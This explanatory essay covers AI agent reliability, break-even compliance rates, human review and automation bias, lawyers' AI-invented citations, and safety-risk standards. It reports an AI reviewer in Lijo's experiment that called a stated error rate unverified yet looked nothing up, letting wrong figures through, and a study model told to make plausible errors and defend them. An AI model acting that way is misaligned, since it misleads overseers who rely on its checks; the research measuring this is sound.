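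The right measure depends on who sees the failures. A programmer who can run an agent four times and keep a version that passes the tests benefits from a high pass@4, but an airline whose chatbot gets the same question from four customers needs a high pass^4.

### Retries, reviews and checkpoints

Compounding assumes that every violation survives to the end of the job, and a retry can prevent that. Let d be the detection rate, the share of violations that a check catches before they take effect, and let r be the chance that a second attempt succeeds. A violation rate of v then falls to

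v × (1 − d × r).

If the model violates each instruction with probability v = 1 percent, a job of fifty instructions succeeds 61 percent of the time without retries. If a check catches 90 percent of violations and a retry works 99 percent of the time, the job success rate rises to 95 percent. If the check catches only half of the violations, the rate rises to 78 percent. If the model always fails the same instruction, the retry success rate r is zero and retrying doesn't help, but the check can still alert someone to the failure.

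Results on actual agents suggest that r is often low. In Cuadron and Gupta's trials, the average agent completed 51 percent of chains on one attempt and 71 percent at least once in eight attempts. If every chain had the same chance of success and attempts were independent, it would have completed almost every chain at least once in eight attempts.

Self-correction depends on d, and the results for d are worse. The researchers asked each of the ten models to judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, some written by the model itself and some by others. Half of the pieces were wrong. On average, the models judged correctly 53 percent of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, while three strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. A second agent is therefore a weak check if it has no more information than the first.

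Outside feedback helped more. When the researchers sent the message "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair, the agents completed 59 percent of chains instead of 51. Individual gains ranged from 1 to 22 points. For the two models they tried it on, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. But repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and a working feature broke at some point in 3 to 9 percent more of the chains. Occasional false alarms did little harm. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most 2 points.

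A checkpoint is a verified point in the work that the agent can return to if a later step fails. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, its next request failed no more often than it would have on code that had been right all along. A long job with checkpoints can therefore behave like several short ones. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and a perfect check runs only at the end, an agent that starts over after each failure needs about 56 steps on average to produce one clean job. It needs about 26 if the check runs every five steps, and about 21 if it runs after every step.

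These calculations assume that the agent can undo a failed step. An action it can't undo, such as sending an email, has to be checked beforehand.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, the average share of tasks it gets right. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

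They used two benchmarks. From GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, they took 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers kept the other 26.

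The agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it. The researchers also wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs they made a fifth of the tool calls fail, or changed the format of dates and field names. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model searched the record for broken rules.

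They grouped the results into four dimensions, which they drew from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What it asks | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result on the same task? | average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Robustness | Does it cope with rewording, faults and new formats? | accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
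| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

The consistency formula gives a task a score of 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. Over many runs, the model with the blind spot would score 1 and the erratic model 0.64, although their compliance rates are equal. The full consistency score also measures how similar the agent's actions and costs were across runs. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster.

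Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency, which compares success and failure across runs, stayed low for all the models. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put it at 30 to 75 percent. According to the later version of the study, readers found a mistake in how an earlier draft stated that calculation, so the range is best taken as approximate.

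Agents chose much the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but many lost accuracy when only the wording of the request changed. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it was little help in deciding which answers to check. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

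The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might change the results. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgment, and the choice of metrics is partly subjective. Turning off random sampling may also make agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

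The consistency formula can also mislead when it is used to track progress. An agent that always fails a task scores 1. If a newer agent succeeds on four runs out of five, its consistency on that task falls to 0.36, although most users would consider the newer agent much better. Some of the apparent lack of progress may therefore come from tasks that agents once always failed and now usually solve. Pass^5 would have risen or stayed level on such tasks, because consistent failure scores 0. However, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a public summary of the study, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model, so the inconsistency isn't a product of the formula.

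### Whether enough accuracy would make consistency redundant

Reliability needs its own measure because two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail differently, one on a fixed set of tasks and the other unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would not need a separate measure, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. But they argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep building harder ones.

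In their post, Rabanser and colleagues say that for agents that act alone where the stakes are high, they think reliability would stop being a separate problem at somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They note that a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in about three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 percent to be as hard as the step from 90 to 99.

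Newer models offer a partial test of the objection. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers estimated a model's chance of getting a whole family right when it attempts each question four times, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16.

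| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent on the 16-answer measure.

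GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much like the model with the blind spot. Its first three figures are nearly equal, so when it fails a question it nearly always fails it again, and three more tries would raise its score by a tenth of a point. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is far more erratic, and retries would help it a lot if there were a way to pick out the right answer.

In these results, repeated attempts at the same question are strongly related, while failures on different variants are only weakly related. If all 16 of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers to each family were independent, it would get only 70 percent of families completely right, compared with an actual 92.4 percent. For the best 12 models, the family score was only 2 to 8 points higher than it would be if the four variants were independent, and most families that a model failed had just one question it struggled with. Passing one version of a request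 is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass a similar one.

Kelly and colleagues' results partly support the objection. Single-attempt accuracy ranks the models in almost the same order as the stricter measure, and Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra, which tie at 96.8 percent on one attempt, differ by less than the margin of error on 16 attempts. Consistency also rises quickly as accuracy nears its limit. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, single-attempt accuracy rose by 1 point and the family score by 9. Single-attempt accuracy could often be enough to tell which model is more consistent, but it doesn't show how often a run of jobs will go wrong or whether a retry would help.

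The percentages should not be applied to ordinary work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, which makes the set harder for models than everyday requests. Visual mistakes account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and only 13 of the 136 families test whether a model obeys a constraint. People who tried the original question in each family without tools got 91 percent right on a single attempt, but nobody measured how often they would get 16 in a row right.

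## Break-even rates, and drafting that a person reviews

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on the value of a success and the loss from a failure. The break-even rate is the compliance rate at which expected gains from successes equal expected losses from failures. A model below this rate costs its owner money on average, even if it follows most of its instructions.

### Deriving the rate

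Suppose each success brings a gain of B and each failure a loss of L. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average result per case is

p × B − (1 − p) × L.

This is positive when

p > L / (L + B).

Put another way, the model needs more than L/B successes for every failure. The formula works for single instructions or whole jobs, as long as p, B and L all refer to the same unit.

OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, a guide for developers, applies this reasoning to a customer-service help desk. A case that the AI solves in place of a person saves $20. In 95 percent of failures, the customer ends up with a human agent unnecessarily, which costs $40. In the other 5 percent, the customer is frustrated enough to leave the company, which costs $1,000. The average loss per failure is

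L = 0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $88,

and the break-even rate is 88/108, or 81.5 percent. In 1,000 cases at that rate, 815 successes save $16,300 and 185 failures cost $16,280. The guide counts every kind of failure, including inability, so its accuracy figure is broader than a compliance rate, but the arithmetic is the same.

The break-even rate rises quickly with the cost of failure. The next table keeps the gain at $20.

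| Average loss per failure | Break-even rate | Successes needed per failure |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | 1 |
| $88 | 81.5% | 4.4 |
| $1,000 | 98.0% | 50 |
| $10,000 | 99.8% | 500 |
| $100,000 | 99.98% | 5,000 |

The help desk's managers decided that 85 percent accuracy could be acceptable if most of the failures were early handovers to a person, which cost little. For fraud cases, where a wrong decision was very costly, they kept a person in charge and used the AI as an assistant.

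### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares using the model with an alternative worth nothing. If the best alternative is worth V per case, the condition becomes

p > (L + V) / (L + B).

If the company could rent a rival model that nets $10 a case, the break-even rate for this one would rise from 81.5 to 90.7 percent. If the human agents also lose customers, at an uncounted average cost of $5 a case, V is −$5 and the break-even rate falls to 76.9 percent.

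The break-even rate also depends on whose losses the formula includes. The $88 is the company's loss, but a customer who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot loses something too. If each failure costs the customer $50, counting both losses raises the break-even rate to 87.3 percent. The company has little financial reason to include the customer's loss, which is one argument for separate limits on harm to third parties.

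L is usually a guess, and the answer can depend heavily on it. At 85 percent accuracy, the help desk makes $3.80 a case if 5 percent of failures drive a customer away, but it loses money if that share is above 7.6 percent. Rare disasters are even harder to allow for. If one failure in 1,000 cost $100,000, the average loss would be about $188 and the break-even rate 90.4 percent. But a pilot with 185 failures would have an 83 percent chance of containing no such case, so its managers would probably set the threshold too low. One loss of $100,000 also has the same effect on the average as 5,000 missed gains of $20, so a small firm that couldn't survive that loss should demand a higher rate than the formula gives.

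A team that can't agree on L can instead calculate how large L would have to be to change the decision. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calls this the break-even defect cost and calculates it by dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

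Lijo applies this to an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time, while those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting averaged 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. The AI therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, and few wrong answers to a client can be corrected that quickly.

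### Adding a reviewer

A person who reads the output before it takes effect can stop some of the violations. If the reviewer's detection rate is d, the share of outputs that still go out with a violation is

residual rate = (1 − p) × (1 − d).

If the model complies 95 percent of the time and reviewers catch 80 percent of the failures, then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent, of drafts still fail after review. A model that complied 99 percent of the time would have the same failure rate without review. The formula assumes that reviewers correctly fix every failure they catch and leave good drafts alone.

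*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates a similar product. It multiplies how often models gave wrong answers in confident language by how often people relied on confident answers (65 percent on average). For GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, the result was nearly 10 percent.

Reviewing takes time, and the time can exceed what the model saves. Let H be the time a task takes by hand, M the time spent getting a draft from the model, and C the time spent checking it. If the reviewer redoes every failed draft from scratch, the average time is M + C + (1 − p) × H. This is less than H only if

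p > (M + C) / H.

Once M + C reaches H, even a perfect model saves nothing.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, provides realistic values. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. If the model takes a few minutes to run, about 28 percent of its drafts have to be good enough for it to save time. GPT-4o's drafts beat the human expert's 12.5 percent of the time, so using it would have slowed the work down. o4-mini roughly broke even at 29.1 percent. GPT-5 reached 39 percent, which made the work 1.12 times as fast.

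These estimates are probably too pessimistic about time, because they assume that any draft that didn't beat the expert's must be redone completely, and many such drafts were usable. Lijo calculates that if repairs took no time, GPT-5 would make the work 3.6 times as fast. Even a perfect, instant model could not make it more than 3.7 times as fast unless checking became quicker. But *GDPval* also assumes that reviewers miss nothing, and it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. Graders rated roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

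With short texts, reviewing a draft can take up all the time it saves. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at New York University found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply to a patient, and that reviewing and editing may offset longer-term gains. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings in pilots, where clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it. Many clinicians still felt that the drafts had reduced their workload, so timing users is a much better way to learn whether a tool saves time than asking them.

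People can review less by checking only the doubtful cases, although how well this works varies between systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of cases for one system and 29.6 percent for the other.

### How well people catch a model's errors

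The 80 percent detection rate above was an assumption, and people often do worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of this bias. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rates were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

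If reviewers caught only 45 percent of a 95 percent model's violations, the violation rate after review would be 2.75 percent instead of 1 percent. The radiologists' figures don't transfer directly to other work, because the AI was simulated and gave wrong advice unusually often. But they show that expertise doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. In an experiment described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

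Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied tasks closer to everyday drafting. They had 77 people summarise a scientific article and plan a trip using a model instructed to make plausible mistakes (11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice) and to defend them if challenged. In the trip-planning task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. Those who kept few pasted less and revised what they pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the model, and several said they already had an outline in mind. Some of the people who relied too much on the model questioned it but accepted its justification.

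Wrong advice can also displace a person's own correct judgement. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered questions with or without advice from an AI that was usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that with the AI available, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44 to 3 percent and accuracy from 27 to 9 percent, while confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this, according to the study, although The Next Web says it barely helped.

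Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical notes, reports that human checking cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. That implies a detection rate of about 88 percent, if the checkers introduced no errors of their own. The conditions probably helped, because the clinicians would often have known what the patient said and, with mistakes in so many notes, had good reason to look for them.

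Omissions are particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record* mentions this problem in clinicians, and automatic checkers have it too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so some systems may have caught errors by flagging a great deal. These results suggest that someone reviewing a drafting assistant's work will miss violations of "mention the cancellation fee" more often than violations of "don't mention the discount".

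Attempts to make reviewers more careful have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning raised the share of participants who reported noticing any errors from 81.6 to 93 percent, though this doesn't show that they caught most of the errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display of an agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), people who researched a system's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

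A company therefore can't assume that its reviewer has a particular detection rate. It can estimate the rate by planting known errors in drafts, as Liu and colleagues did, and counting how many the reviewer misses.

### Whether detection falls as models improve

In theory, even a perfectly rational reviewer catches a smaller share of errors as the model gets better. In Lijo's model of checking, a draft contains at most one important error, and finding it takes five minutes on average. Repairing it takes ten minutes, while missing it costs ten hours later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is above

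5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%.

The reviewer stops there, however good or bad the model was to begin with. Lijo's formulas give the following results.

| Drafts without an error | Checking time | Detection rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 95% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 98% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 99% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 99.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

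Between 80 and 99 percent, a better model saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, would improve the finished work, because the reviewer would keep checking until the remaining risk was lower. The result that accuracy stays exactly the same depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people search, but it generally makes sense to check less when the model is better.

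Real reviewers also have trouble staying alert. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80 percent of violations would together miss 4 percent, but reviewers who see equally few errors tend to make the same mistakes, so a second reviewer may help less than expected.

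Paying reviewers for results also becomes less practical as models improve. Suppose that checking a draft costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80 percent of violations, and that the employer pays a bonus for each correct draft. With a model that follows instructions in 95 percent of drafts, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by 4 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed $25 for checking to be worthwhile. At 99 percent it must exceed $125, and at 99.9 percent, $1,250. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that under such a scheme the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that a rational manager might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

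These are theoretical results, and few experiments vary the quality of the AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poor AI or none.

Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, would trust drafts too much. The reviewer checked briefs of nine financial figures against company filings, and 30 percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews,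 it called the rate unverified and then looked up nothing. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but it is relevant to the many companies that now use one model to check another.

Finished work doesn't necessarily get worse when reviewers catch a smaller share of violations. If a model complies 95 percent of the time and a reviewer catches 80 percent of its violations, 1 percent of drafts still contain a violation after review. A 99 percent model can do no worse than that, even if the reviewer catches nothing, unless the reviewer also spoils correct drafts. The risk of worse results is greater when the model improves only slightly. If compliance rises from 95 to 97 percent but detection falls from 80 percent to below 67 percent, more violations remain than before. The risk is also greater when people know something the model doesn't and stop using that knowledge, as the recruiters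 may have done.

The detection rate can fall even if the reviewer is as careful as ever. Suppose five drafts in 100 each contain one violation, and the reviewer catches the four obvious violations but misses the fifth, which is well hidden. Detection is 80 percent and one bad draft gets through. If a new model eliminates the four obvious violations, compliance rises to 99 percent and detection falls to zero. The company has less editing to do, but its risk is unchanged because one bad draft still gets through.

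### Different rates for visible and hidden failures

A drafting assistant therefore needs at least two thresholds. Anyone who reads the draft can see some failures, such as a letter that is too long or too casual, but can catch others only by checking something outside the text. An invented citation looks like a real one, and the name of a patient or client looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know it is confidential.

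The threshold is low when failures are visible. Suppose a letter takes 15 minutes to write by hand, and instructing the model and reading its draft takes five. A good draft saves ten minutes and a useless one wastes five, so the break-even rate is 5/15, or 33 percent. In practice the user can often fix a draft's tone in less time than it would take to start again, which lowers the threshold further. The threshold is higher if the user could choose another assistant. If that assistant saves eight minutes per letter on average, this one must produce a good draft 87 percent of the time to match it.

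Even obvious faults sometimes go uncorrected. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) reports that journalists filmed videos from AI-written scripts without fixing phrases the model had made up. A visible fault does little harm only if someone reads the draft with some attention.

Hidden failures cause larger losses, and the reviewer probably catches fewer of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. The next table still assumes that the reviewer catches 80 percent of failures, and it ignores the cost of repairing the ones caught.

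| Failure | Gain from a good draft | Loss if it gets through | Break-even rate with 80% detection | Without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation in a legal brief | $200 | $39,000 | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Confidential detail in a reply to a patient | $0.83 | $5,000 | 99.92% | 99.98% |

The $39,000 is roughly what one lawyer had to pay in a case described below, and $0.83 is the value of 20 seconds of a clinician's time at $150 an hour. The other amounts are illustrative. For simplicity, the last column uses the same gain, although skipping review would also save time.

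These rates apply to whole drafts. If a brief has 20 citations, the model must get each one right about 99.87 percent of the time for 97.5 percent of such briefs to contain no invented citations. The patient reply needs a higher rate than the brief because its gain is so small, even though its assumed loss is an eighth as large. In one study included in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, GPT-4 disclosed unsolicited confidential information in fewer than 1 percent of its replies to messages from teenagers or adults acting for them. The threshold in the table allows only about one violation in 1,200 replies, so "fewer than 1 percent" is too imprecise to show whether the model met it.

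### Court filings with invented citations

OpenAI's guide contrasts writing bad text that a human has to fix with refunding a customer $1,000 instead of $100. This reflects a common view that drafting is low-stakes. That view is reasonable if someone does fix the text, but legal briefs show that drafting errors can do harm when nobody corrects them.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually false citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. By October 2026 the count had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. The database can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Some of the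 growth may come from wider use of AI and more vigilant courts.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a submission that cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

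Penalties have since gone much higher. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended the case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. A client whose case is ended this way may lose far more than the lawyer does.

If the loss is $5,000 instead of $39,000, the break-even rate for a reviewed brief falls from 97.5 to 83 percent. A lawyer who considered only a fine of that size could rationally accept an invented citation in one brief out of six. The client and the judge who has to look for the invented cases would presumably want a stricter threshold.

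The output of specialist tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research systems produced false or misleading material 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. If 17 percent of briefs had such a fault, a reviewer would need to catch 97.5 percent of the faulty briefs to break even on the table's figures.

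Detection that good is realistic for some faults. A person or a program can look up every cited case, so a case that doesn't exist should be easy to find. A false statement about a real case is harder to find, because somebody has to read the decision. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases with invented quotations. When told the quotations didn't exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI.

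Review can also fail because the reviewer has no time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers were responsible for a Delaware brief that cited invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said the filing had arrived at the last minute. The brief nominally had several reviewers, but none of them caught the invented authorities, so the detection rate was zero.

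Many filings have no professional reviewer. In an analysis quoted by Willison, Riana Pfefferkorn found that most of the US cases in Charlotin's database come from people representing themselves. They often can't tell whether a citation is real or what they may lose by using a false one. In a 2023 Maine case in the database, a court dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited invented cases and ordered the litigant to pay legal fees. The 99.5 percent threshold for unreviewed drafts applies to such users, and it is too low if an invented citation can make them lose a claim worth more than $39,000.

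## Standards of tolerable risk and how to turn them into a rate

A break-even rate allows any amount of harm if the gains are large enough, and it usually includes only the losses of whoever calculates it. Regulators of dangerous industries add a limit on the risk that any one person may bear. They call a risk tolerable if people accept it in return for a benefit, provided someone keeps it under control. Regulators state these limits in deaths or accidents, but a few assumptions about how people use a product are enough to convert them into a rate of broken instructions.

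### Britain's three bands

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), first developed its approach to tolerable risk for nuclear power. It published the original version in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a new nuclear power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the approach to hazards in general and sorts risks into three bands.

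| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops or changes, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
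| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available |

A person's risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so an extra yearly risk of one in a million increases it by one ten-thousandth of its value. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite" because the risk in most industries is much lower. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services.

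The top band protects individuals regardless of the benefit to everyone else. In the middle band, how much more the operator must do depends on the costs and benefits. HSE doesn't rely on costs and benefits alone because they set no upper bound on risk.

"As low as reasonably practicable" means more than staying below the upper limit. Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, English courts have expected employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a triage chatbot with a million users causes ten deaths a year, which is 1 in 100,000 per user and well inside the tolerable band. A better model would halve the number. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, and "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit (both figures are assumptions), the operator has to buy the better model unless it costs more than

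5 × £2 million × 3 = £30 million a year.

A compliance rate that satisfies this test today may therefore fail it next year, if a better model comes out at a similar price.

A low average risk doesn't always satisfy HSE either. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk.

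HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

### Failure rates in engineering and aviation

Engineers need a limit for each component as well as for the whole activity. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides four safety integrity levels. For example, pressure in a chemical tank might reach a deadly level once in ten years without intervention, while the owner will tolerate this only once in 10,000 years. An automatic shutdown system then has to work at least 999 times out of 1,000, which puts it at level 3.

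| Level | Systems that act occasionally: dangerous failures per demand | Systems in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

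Rabanser and colleagues describe level 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, the strict end of the band for occasional use.

A violation rate resembles the figures in the middle column, because the model faces a demand each time an instruction applies. GPT-5 failed 4.1 percent of the original IFEval prompts, which is numerically within the range for level 1.

Aviation has the best-known target. US and European regulators want each possible catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. They allow less severe failures more often, up to once in 100,000 hours for those they class as major. According to their guidance, the one-in-a-billion limit was based on past accidents. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or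 one per 10 million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

The target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators also forbid designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. By that principle, no system should rely solely on a model following instructions to prevent a disaster, even if the model's compliance rate is excellent.

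### Standards without a number

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets no acceptable rate. The manufacturer has to write down its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and reduce the risks that exceed the criteria. It should try a safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings. If a risk is still too high and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may proceed with the device only if its medical benefits outweigh the risk.

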